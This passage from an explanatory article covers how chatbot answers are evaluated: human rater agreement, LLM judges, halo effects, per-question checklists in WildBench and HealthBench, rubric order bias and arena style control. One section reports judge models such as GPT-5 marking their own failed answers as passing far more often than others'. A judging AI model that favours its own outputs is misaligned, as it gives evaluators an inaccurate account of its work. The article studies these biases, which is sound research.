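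Some raters use comparison to make their absolute scores more consistent. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the chip company NVIDIA's collection of 21,362 rated answers. The raters scored both answers to a prompt one after the other because early trials suggested this gave better-calibrated scores.

### Where evaluators disagree

HELM Instruct's evaluators disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The judge models' scores were closest to people's on harmlessness and completeness. On understandability, the models' scores were extremely compressed: they gave most answers 5 out of 5, while people gave lower scores more often.

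*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation from the South Korean university KAIST, had trouble with much the same qualities. It defines twelve skills and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means for each one. GPT-4 picks the three skills that matter most for a question, so that an answer to a logic puzzle does not earn points for readability. People and GPT-4 then scored four models' answers to 200 questions. The table shows six of the skills. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, like Cohen's kappa, but also works for scales and for more than two raters.

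| Skill | Agreement among people (alpha) | Correlation between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.896 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.755 |
| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.656 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.747 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.223 |

People hardly agreed about readability, so GPT-4 had no clear human standard to match. GPT-4 was not very consistent either, as its agreement with itself over three runs was 0.329 for readability, compared with 0.925 for logical correctness.

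Ye and colleagues attribute the low figures to subjectivity. Another likely cause is that most chatbots write readable prose. In FLASK, GPT-4 gave even Vicuna-13B an average above 4.5 for readability, and when scores vary this little, random differences can hide the real ones. Harmlessness scores were also close to the maximum, yet people agreed about them fairly well, perhaps because harmful answers are rare but obvious.

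Newer judge models have similar weaknesses. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found understandability to be the least reliable criterion on a set of conversations. On answers from HelpSteer2, reliability was 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence, compared with 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity.

It is less clear whether separate scores make a judge model agree more with people. In FLASK, GPT-4's rank correlation with human scores was 0.680 when it scored each skill and 0.641 when it gave one overall score. The comparison favoured separate scores, because the researchers used the overall score for every skill, and a single score could not reflect a model's strengths and weaknesses. Removing the reference answer had a much larger effect, lowering the correlation to 0.516. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports the opposite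 for essays, where judge models agreed with people more about overall quality than about separate traits.

FLASK's separate scores showed that Vicuna nearly matched GPT-3.5 on readability and conciseness but was well behind on logic and knowledge. LMSYS's claim that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality did not reflect this difference.

### The halo effect

Separate scores are useful only if the evaluator judges each quality separately. A rater who likes an answer may score it higher on every quality, including ones it lacks. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces it to Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on human ratings.

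The human ratings in HelpSteer2 show how hard it is to detect. Raters scored five attributes from 0 to 4:

| Attribute | Average score | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

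An answer's correctness score predicts its helpfulness score almost perfectly. This could be a halo effect, but wrong answers are rarely helpful, so a careful rater would also give the two attributes similar scores. Verbosity scores were almost unrelated to helpfulness scores, so the raters did not simply give every attribute the same score.

Judge models seem to distinguish less between the qualities. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judge models on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult Chatbot Arena questions. The judges compared each answer with the same baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so averaging such scores counts much the same impression several times.

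A halo explains the overall verdicts less well. If one impression determined both the criterion scores and the verdict, the scores should predict the verdict well. They left only 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, but 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched on and about 90% with it off. Some of that unexplained variation may be due to a technical fault, because the researchers' program recorded "no preference" when it could not find a verdict in the judge's text. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts were mostly based on something other than its own scores, which is a different failure from a halo.

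High correlations also depend on which answers the judges see. If half the models are good at everything and half are bad at everything, even an ideal judge's scores for different qualities will correlate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly warns that reliability figures depend partly on the answers, not just on the judge. The best way to check for this is to have people score the same texts. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) did this with summaries and found that judge models' scores for different qualities correlated much more strongly than people's did, even when GPT-4 was the judge.

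Sunkavalli's result on essays was less damning. The study measured how closely a rater's scores for different traits moved together after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the rater's strictness. The median for judge models was 0.19 on one set of English essays and 0.37 on another. The values for the two trained people were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli leaves the question open because an earlier comparison, which was planned in advance but used different essays for judge models and people, had the opposite result.

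A person's overall impression can even predict the reference score for a single quality better than their own rating of that quality does. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a human rater's overall scores for language learners' essays correlated at 0.762 with the reference scores for logicality, while the same rater's logicality scores correlated at 0.723. Judge models showed a similar pattern.

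A more direct test is to damage one quality on purpose and see which scores fall. Bhat and Varma did this with summaries, dialogues and essays in *What makes the whole?*. The judges' trait scores explained 76% to 93% of the variation in their overall scores, but this did not guarantee that a judge would respond when the researchers damaged a particular trait. The judges' ranking of the traits by importance also barely correlated with people's (Kendall's tau from −0.07 to 0.20).

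Asking about each dimension in a separate prompt helps. When Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judge models, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. HELM Instruct already used a separate prompt for each dimension. The drawback is that each answer needs five requests instead of one. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores a lot but did not change the order of the models, so it is probably worth the extra requests only if somebody will use the individual scores.

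Overlapping dimensions can still be worth keeping. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found that its five criteria probably measured only two or three underlying qualities, yet each added some information to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work.

Judges distinguish conciseness most clearly from the other qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities behind many scores, to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style were all closely tied to one general factor (loadings of 0.81 to 0.84), but conciseness was not (−0.10). In FLASK, models that wrote longer answers scored higher on completeness (a correlation of 0.74 across twelve models) and lower on conciseness (−0.73). Judges can therefore express the trade-off between the two gym-shoe answers if they are asked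 about each quality. An overall verdict may not reflect it, since Feuer and colleagues found that their judges ignored conciseness when choosing a winner. However, conciseness is one of the two qualities on which HELM Instruct's evaluators agreed least.

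## WildBench and HealthBench: checklists written for each question

HELM Instruct's evaluators answer the same five questions about every response, whatever the topic. This makes scores easy to compare across prompts, but the evaluator has to decide what "complete" or "helpful" means for each one. Newer benchmarks define this in advance with a separate checklist for each prompt. Each item on the checklist is a criterion that a response either meets or fails.

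One user asked a chatbot for an essay on the G20 summit's effects on the world economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people. It had to be poetic, run to more than 1,200 words, use a lot of data and include some references to ancient Indian history. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, turned this request into a checklist with questions such as these:

- Is the essay longer than 1,200 words?
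- Is the language poetic, with a wide vocabulary?
- Does the essay give plenty of facts and data about the summit's effects?
- Does it discuss the role of young people?
- Does it refer to ancient Indian history?
- Is it clearly and logically structured?

No one could tell from a relevance score of 3 that the essay had left out ancient India. The checklist still leaves room for judgement because, although a word counter can settle the first item, two readers may well disagree about the second.

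### Scores and comparisons in WildBench

WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between chatbots and real users. Lin and colleagues removed very short and very long requests, near-duplicates, and tasks that three strong models all rated easy. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and people reviewed the checklists.

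The prompt instructs the judge model, GPT-4-Turbo, to use the checklist as a guide without limiting itself to the list. The model does not score an answer by counting ticked items. For the pointwise measure, WB-Score, it analyses one answer, lists strengths and weaknesses, and gives a score from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means a fair answer with problems such as factual errors. Lin and colleagues then subtract 5 from each score and double the result, so an 8 becomes a 6. This widens the gaps between models' scores without changing their order.

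For the pairwise measure, WB-Reward, the judge compares a model's answer with those of three fixed opponents: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B. A model earns 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if it is slightly better and 0 for a tie, and loses the same amounts if its answer is worse. The final score is the average over all tasks and opponents. An optional rule turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set limit, and a limit of 500 characters worked best. Evaluating a model costs about $5 with WB-Score and three to four times as much with WB-Reward.

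### Agreement with the arena

Lin and colleagues compared both measures with Chatbot Arena's ratings for hard English prompts from May 2024. They also included two older benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use a single fixed opponent. AlpacaEval has 805 mostly simple tasks, such as naming the capital of Australia, and more than 20 of them ask for recipes. It also has a length-controlled version, which adjusts the win rate for answer length. Over 57% of Arena-Hard's 500 tasks are about coding.

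Fourteen models had results on every measure. The table shows how each measure correlated with the arena ratings. The second column of figures is recalculated from the published scores, with a different model in sixth place.

| Measure | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, top 6 with Qwen1.5-72B as sixth | Pearson, all 14 | Kendall's tau, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.90 | 0.973 | 0.912 |
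| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.91 | 0.940 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.890 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.72 | 0.951 | 0.818 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.865 | 0.80 | 0.952 | 0.868 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the top six models because new models will have to compete with the best existing ones. Both WildBench measures do better than the other benchmarks on those six. Across all 14 models, only WB-Reward does, putting 4 of the 91 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5 for Arena-Hard, 6 for AlpacaEval and 7 for WB-Score.

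Six models are very few for a correlation. The sixth was Llama-3-8B, with an arena rating of 1144, while Qwen1.5-72B was narrowly excluded with 1143. Swapping these two lowers WB-Reward's correlation from 0.98 to 0.90 and length-controlled AlpacaEval's from 0.89 to 0.72. WildBench still has the higher correlation after the swap, but the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

The correlations over all 14 models are higher because the models range widely in strength, which also helped MT-Bench's ranking. The arena ratings run from 980 to 1251, so the best model should beat the worst in about 83% of votes. Even the average length of a model's answers correlates with the ratings at 0.55.

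A simple formula shows how much the range matters. Suppose a benchmark estimates each model's rating with a random error. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the true ratings and $e$ that of the errors, the correlation is roughly

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

For the 14 models, $s$ is about 80 points, so an error of 20 points gives a correlation of 0.97, about what WB-Reward achieved. For the ten best models in the arena's text ranking of November 2026, $s$ is only about 9 points, and the same benchmark with the same error would have a correlation of about 0.4. It would rank two models 19 points apart in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

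Claude 3 Opus was rated 19 points above Llama-3-70B (1232 to 1213), but WB-Reward put them in the wrong order, with 20.1 for Opus and 21.0 for Llama. Opus did better against Claude 3 Haiku, and Llama did better against the other two opponents, so the choice of opponents decided the order. WB-Score and Arena-Hard had lower correlations but ranked this pair correctly.

It is also unclear how much the checklists contributed. When Lin and colleagues removed them from the WB-Score prompt, the correlation over all models fell by 0.020, from 0.925 to 0.905. But their main results give 0.940 for what seems to be the same measure with checklists. The drop is only slightly larger than the unexplained difference of 0.015 between the two figures with checklists.

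The choice of tasks can matter more. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, a specially trained version of Llama-3-8B scored 44.7%, while the far larger Llama-3-70B scored only 34.4%. On WB-Score, the larger model led 60.4 to 53.9. Lin and colleagues attribute AlpacaEval's result to its choice of tasks and weaker judging prompt.

Researchers still use AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used both to test models they had trained with automatically written checklists. Their best version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 19 points on AlpacaEval but only 9.5 on the length-controlled version, so about half of the gain may have come from longer answers.

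### HealthBench: points for and against

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, the checklist determines the score directly. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, which has 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians' criteria add points for things an answer should do and subtract points if it does things it should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

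The judge model, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, without the criterion's point value. It decides whether the answer meets the criterion, so a good answer should get the verdict "not met" on a negative criterion such as "is overly verbose".

If criterion $k$ is worth $w_k$ points, and $v_k$ is 1 when the answer $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

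The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points. The denominator is the sum of only the positive points, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1.

In one HealthBench conversation, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine will be enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling, can hardly breathe and is turning pale. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash and a longer one from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checklist below is simplified, with invented points, and assumes that the judge finds the longer answer too long.

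| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance immediately | +10 | Met | Met |
| Recommends an adrenaline injector if there is one | +7 | Met | Met |
| Says to inject into the outer thigh | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Says the friend needs hospital care even if he improves | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Is too long to follow in an emergency | −5 | Not met | Met |

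The positive points add up to 25. The short answer scores 17/25, or 0.68, and the long one 15/25, or 0.60. Without the last criterion, the long answer would have won with 0.80.

Very different failures can also get the same score. An answer that met every other positive criterion but never mentioned an ambulance would get 15/25, the same as the long answer. Anyone who cares about dangerous omissions has to look at the verdict on each criterion or give the ambulance criterion far more points.

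On the physicians' real checklist, the short answer scored 0.208 and the long one 0.338. Both told the user to call emergency services and use an injector, so a low score does not necessarily mean dangerous advice. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that HealthBench's human-written example answers do not score highly on the physicians' own criteria, probably because long checklists reward thoroughness and people tend to write briefly.

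### Agreement with physicians

To test the judge model, HealthBench's developers collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts.

For the verdict "met", precision $P$ is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians share. Recall $R$ is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 combines the two:

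$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both verdicts count equally. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always chose "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

The result is easy to reproduce, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 with the same judge. That score is far from 1, but the physicians also disagreed with one another in 22.5% of the cases. HealthBench's developers concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, is slightly less favourable to the judge models. On a sample of 52 conversations, they scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, compared with 0.728 for agreement between physicians.

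This test covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. A judge may find these easier to apply, because a specific fact is either in the answer or not, but the test didn't measure this.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and nearly all the rest to the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations would therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of its variation.

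Some evidence suggests that judge models agree more with physicians when they use checklists. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a checklist judge's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a baseline method. The reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 50 answers, though, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Checklist scores also depend on which model is the judge. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models grade the same HealthBench material, and all three reached the same outcome for only about 38% of the pairs. Tkachenko and colleagues had three models score one set of answers on the physicians' criteria. The average score was 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. HealthBench scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even though each verdict is a simple yes or no.

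### The order of the list

Scoring one answer at a time avoids the position bias of comparisons, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias within rubrics. A rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5 is in effect a multiple-choice question, and judges favour scores in certain positions in the list.

They tested six open-weight judge models on chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. Each judge scored every text ten times, with the five score descriptions in a different order each time, so that each description appeared twice in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

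The bias remained with fewer options. Gemma-3-27B was more biased with two options than with five, choosing its preferred position about 59% of the time. Checklists may have the same problem, since they also have two possible verdicts. However, HealthBench's judge fills in "true" or "false" instead of choosing from a list of descriptions, so its bias may be different.

The order of the criteria also affected the scores when judges scored several in one prompt. Qwen3.5-9B rated stories 0.77 points higher for engagement, on a five-point scale, when that criterion came first than when it came fourth. Order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. HealthBench avoids this problem by sending each criterion to the judge in a separate prompt.

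Xu and colleagues then checked whether the order of the score descriptions changed which of four answers to a prompt came first. The winner under the usual order differed from the winner by average score across ten orders on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain part of this, since they are common with whole-number scores and averaging tends to break them. GPT-OSS-120B's winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, even though the model showed almost no preference for any place in the order.

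The remedy is to shuffle the descriptions and average the scores. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, while adding two worked examples reduced the bias by about a third. Agreement with people improved mainly for the most biased judges.

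### Judges marking their own answers

A checklist should leave a judge less room to favour its own answers, especially if the criteria are objective. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with twelve models that wrote and judged answers. It used two benchmarks where a program can determine the correct verdict: IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with automatic tests.

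Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is generally lenient.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant: 1.30 for Qwen 3 235B and 1.08 for Gemma 3 27B. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if the code was its own. Such errors were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

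No program can check whether a HealthBench verdict is right, so the majority verdict of five large judge models served as the reference. After an adjustment for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick did not favour its own answers. Negative criteria were especially prone to this bias, as were criteria about communication and emergency referrals. A bonus of 4.6 points could easily decide which of two leading models ranks higher.

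Still, checklists improve on direct comparisons of two answers, which produced much stronger self-preference in the IFEval experiment. Asking the judges for one overall score worked about as well as using a checklist.

A majority vote among judges from five companies reduced self-preference but did not remove it. On LiveCodeBench, the panel's ratio for GPT-5's code was 4.2, compared with 20 for GPT-5 alone. On IFEval, the panel brought no statistically reliable improvement. Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct. More reasoning did not help. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed did reduce self-preference, but it also changes what the checklist measures. *JHealthBench-L* also publishes a model's rank under a second judge if the model comes from the same developer as the first.

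### Checklists written by language models

Physicians' time is expensive, so many researchers have language models write the checklists. In Rubricon, one of the more elaborate methods, developed by Tkachenko and colleagues, GPT-5.1 writes five draft checklists for a question. A judge model then applies each draft to answers from a strong model and a weak one, and Rubricon keeps the draft that best separates the two.

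Rubricon next looks for gaps in the checklist. For example, GPT-5.1 writes deliberately bad answers whose flaws the checklist might miss, and turns those flaws into new criteria. Rubricon then deletes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. It repeats the adding and deleting once.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the automatic checklists by scoring eight other models' answers to each task twice, once with the automatic checklist and once with one written by experts. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering health, law, finance and other subjects. The average rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the two sets of scores was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method and 0.359 for GPT-5.1's first drafts. On HealthBench, the correlation for the automatic checklists was 0.388.

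A correlation of 0.428 means that the two checklists put roughly 65% of the pairs of answers in the same order, where chance would give 50%. This is weak agreement on individual questions, but the two kinds of checklist might rank the models more similarly, because random differences would partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. It is also hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to the language model without knowing how well two experts' checklists would agree, since those would differ too.

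More criteria do not necessarily make a better checklist. For the peanut question, the first draft's correlation with the physicians' checklist was 0.613. The correlation fell to 0.420 when Rubricon added criteria and rose to 0.925 when Rubricon deleted the weak ones. One deleted criterion required that the answer not present itself as a substitute for emergency care, which an evasive answer could easily satisfy. These changes are probably partly luck, since there were only eight answers.

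Yang and colleagues show how needless criteria can reverse a result. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the checklist has one criterion for the correct answer and two for style. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong style scores 1/3, while a stylish wrong answer scores 2/3. Unequal weights would fix this case, as long as somebody recognised that the style criteria are minor. Rubricon gives critical criteria 5 points and minor ones 1, so the correct answer would win by 5/7 to 2/7.

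Their own method tests each proposed criterion on answers. A language model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits it to comply. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. A second test edits a compliant answer to violate the criterion. Each criterion must pass both tests. Across nine test sets, the resulting checklists picked the better of two answers 79.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for checklists written in one go.

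Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review automatic checklists. Reading only the checklist may not be enough to spot a bad criterion, at least if the reviewer is a language model. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench checklists and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether the original or the altered version was better. It chose correctly in 40% of cases when it read only the checklists, and in 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

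## What arena voters reward

Unlike a checklist, an arena vote doesn't record which qualities made an answer win. To infer these qualities, researchers measure features of both answers, such as length or creativity. They then run a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each feature is associated with winning.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

In the summer of 2024, the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high in Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) suggested that writing style was the reason and introduced style control, which adjusts the ratings for style.

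For each vote, LMSYS counts four things in both answers: tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), headings, lists and pieces of bold text. If the counts for one feature are $a$ and $b$, the relative difference is

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS normalises these differences so that the four features are comparable, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

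$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' ratings on the small scale around zero, $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the four style differences, and each $\gamma$ is the weight on one of those differences. The fit estimates the ratings and weights together. If the weight for length is positive, a model gets less credit for winning with a long answer and more for winning with a short one. The fit can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because each model's answers vary in length.

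LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer gets a bonus of 0.249, or about 43 points on the chess scale. If the two models were otherwise equal, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. The same difference in lists, headings or bold text adds only 3 to 5 points.

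When the formula leaves out length, the weight for lists is more than three times as large. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then also reflects the effect of length.

The adjustment changed some models' places considerably (several models could share a place):

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
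| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, and the two Claude models rose, as the anecdotes had suggested. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus gained even more on hard prompts, rising from 14th to 7th.

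Length has by far the largest weight, but controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it eight. A model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from that of other models, and Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals.

### Emoji, tone and the current ranking

In April 2025 the arena's developers added emoji and tone to the list. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. When the formula included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

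Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena suspects that these votes came from users who had asked the chatbot to roast them. In such requests tone is part of the task, so a correction that treats tone as mere style removes something the user wanted.

The text ranking now controls for style by default, according to the listing site LLM Reference, so the November 2026 ratings quoted earlier are probably already adjusted for it. LMArena's published code adjusts for style using a general method for adding features to the formula. The corrections for left-hand answers and for models from the same company use the same method.

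The weights don't necessarily apply to other tasks. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, and it went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings for the search ranking while it studied the difference. For ordinary chat, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the weights fairly stable over time.

### Where voters and judge models part

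Counting headings is easy, but qualities such as coherence need a judge. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score arena answers on such qualities, then used the scores to explain why judge models and human voters disagree.

Their method, called Bridge, assumes that every pair of answers has a hidden number $Z^h$, which says how strongly people prefer answer B to answer A. The probabilities of the three possible votes follow from it:

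$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha_1 - Z^h), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = 1 - \sigma(\alpha_2 - Z^h)$$

The rest is the probability of a tie. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and the cutoffs $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ determine how common ties are. A judge model has a hidden number of its own, which is a distorted copy of the human one:

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

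Each $x$ is the difference between the answers on one quality. A negative $\gamma$ means people give that quality more weight than the judge does, and a positive $\gamma$ means they give it less.

To estimate all this, Maia Polo and colleagues first measure how likely the judge is to give each verdict. They read the probabilities directly from OpenAI's models and estimate them for the other judges by querying up to 50 times. They convert the probabilities into $Z^l$, then fit the human votes to $Z^l$ and the qualities.

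The study used 5,000 arena questions without follow-ups, each with one human vote, and six models as judges. It started with 47 features. Some were counts, such as the number of words or question marks, and others were scores from 0 to 5 that a language model gave for qualities including coherence, factuality, clarity, conciseness, creativity and engagement. Merging features that rose and fell together shortened the list by about a fifth. The scoring model saw each answer without the question, so it could judge whether an answer was well organised but not whether it was relevant.

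The table shows the coefficients for four of the judges:

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 nano | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −1.02 | −1.61 | −2.05 | Yes |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.64 | −1.10 | −1.27 | Yes |
| Bold text | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Coherence | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.47 | No |
| Conciseness | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.36 | No |

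The last column refers to a correction for testing many features at once. Length, creativity and bold text remained statistically significant after this correction for all six judges, and no other feature did for any judge.

Arena voters favored long and creative answers more than the judges did, and bold text less. This is consistent with the tests in which some judge models preferred padded answers, since judges can favor length but less strongly than voters do. Maia Polo and colleagues explain the gap in creativity by saying that many visitors come to the arena to play, while nobody had told the judges to value creativity. This explanation is only partly right, because the prompt for three of the six judges included an instruction to consider creativity and novelty "when needed".

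The coefficient for coherence measures a difference in taste between voters and judges, so it does not show that voters ignored coherence. It would be zero even if both groups cared about coherence a great deal, as long as they cared equally. There may also have been too little data to detect a modest difference. With half of the arena data, the method found fewer than half of the effects it found with the full set.

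GPT-4.1 nano's length coefficient of −2.05 is four times GPT-4.1's, but this doesn't mean that it undervalued length four times as much. The fit estimates how far the judge's score and each quality shift the human vote, and $\gamma$ is the quality's effect divided by the score's, with the sign reversed. If a judge's score predicts votes poorly, all its coefficients come out large. This seems to have happened here, because the creativity coefficient is between 59% and 68% of the length coefficient for all six judges. The profiles would be similar anyway because all six fits used the same 5,000 human votes, though Maia Polo and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the judges share biases from similar training.

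Bridge can also correct a judge's verdicts. When it had 20 to 320 human votes to learn from, the corrected verdicts matched new human votes more often than the raw ones did, and the stated probabilities were more realistic. The study plots these gains but doesn't give an average. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the judge's probabilities, which doesn't require the qualities. Adding the qualities improved accuracy further on arena votes, but hardly at all on a second dataset of rubric scores. On the arena data, an ordinary regression on the judge's raw probabilities worked about as well as Bridge without the qualities.

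### Why a coefficient is not a cause

Both studies use votes on whatever answers the chatbots wrote, so longer answers may have won because they were better, as with LLMEval's comparisons. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which often makes an answer both longer and better. The regression still attributes part of the win to length. Refusals could have a similar effect, because they are usually short and probably lose for reasons unrelated to their length.

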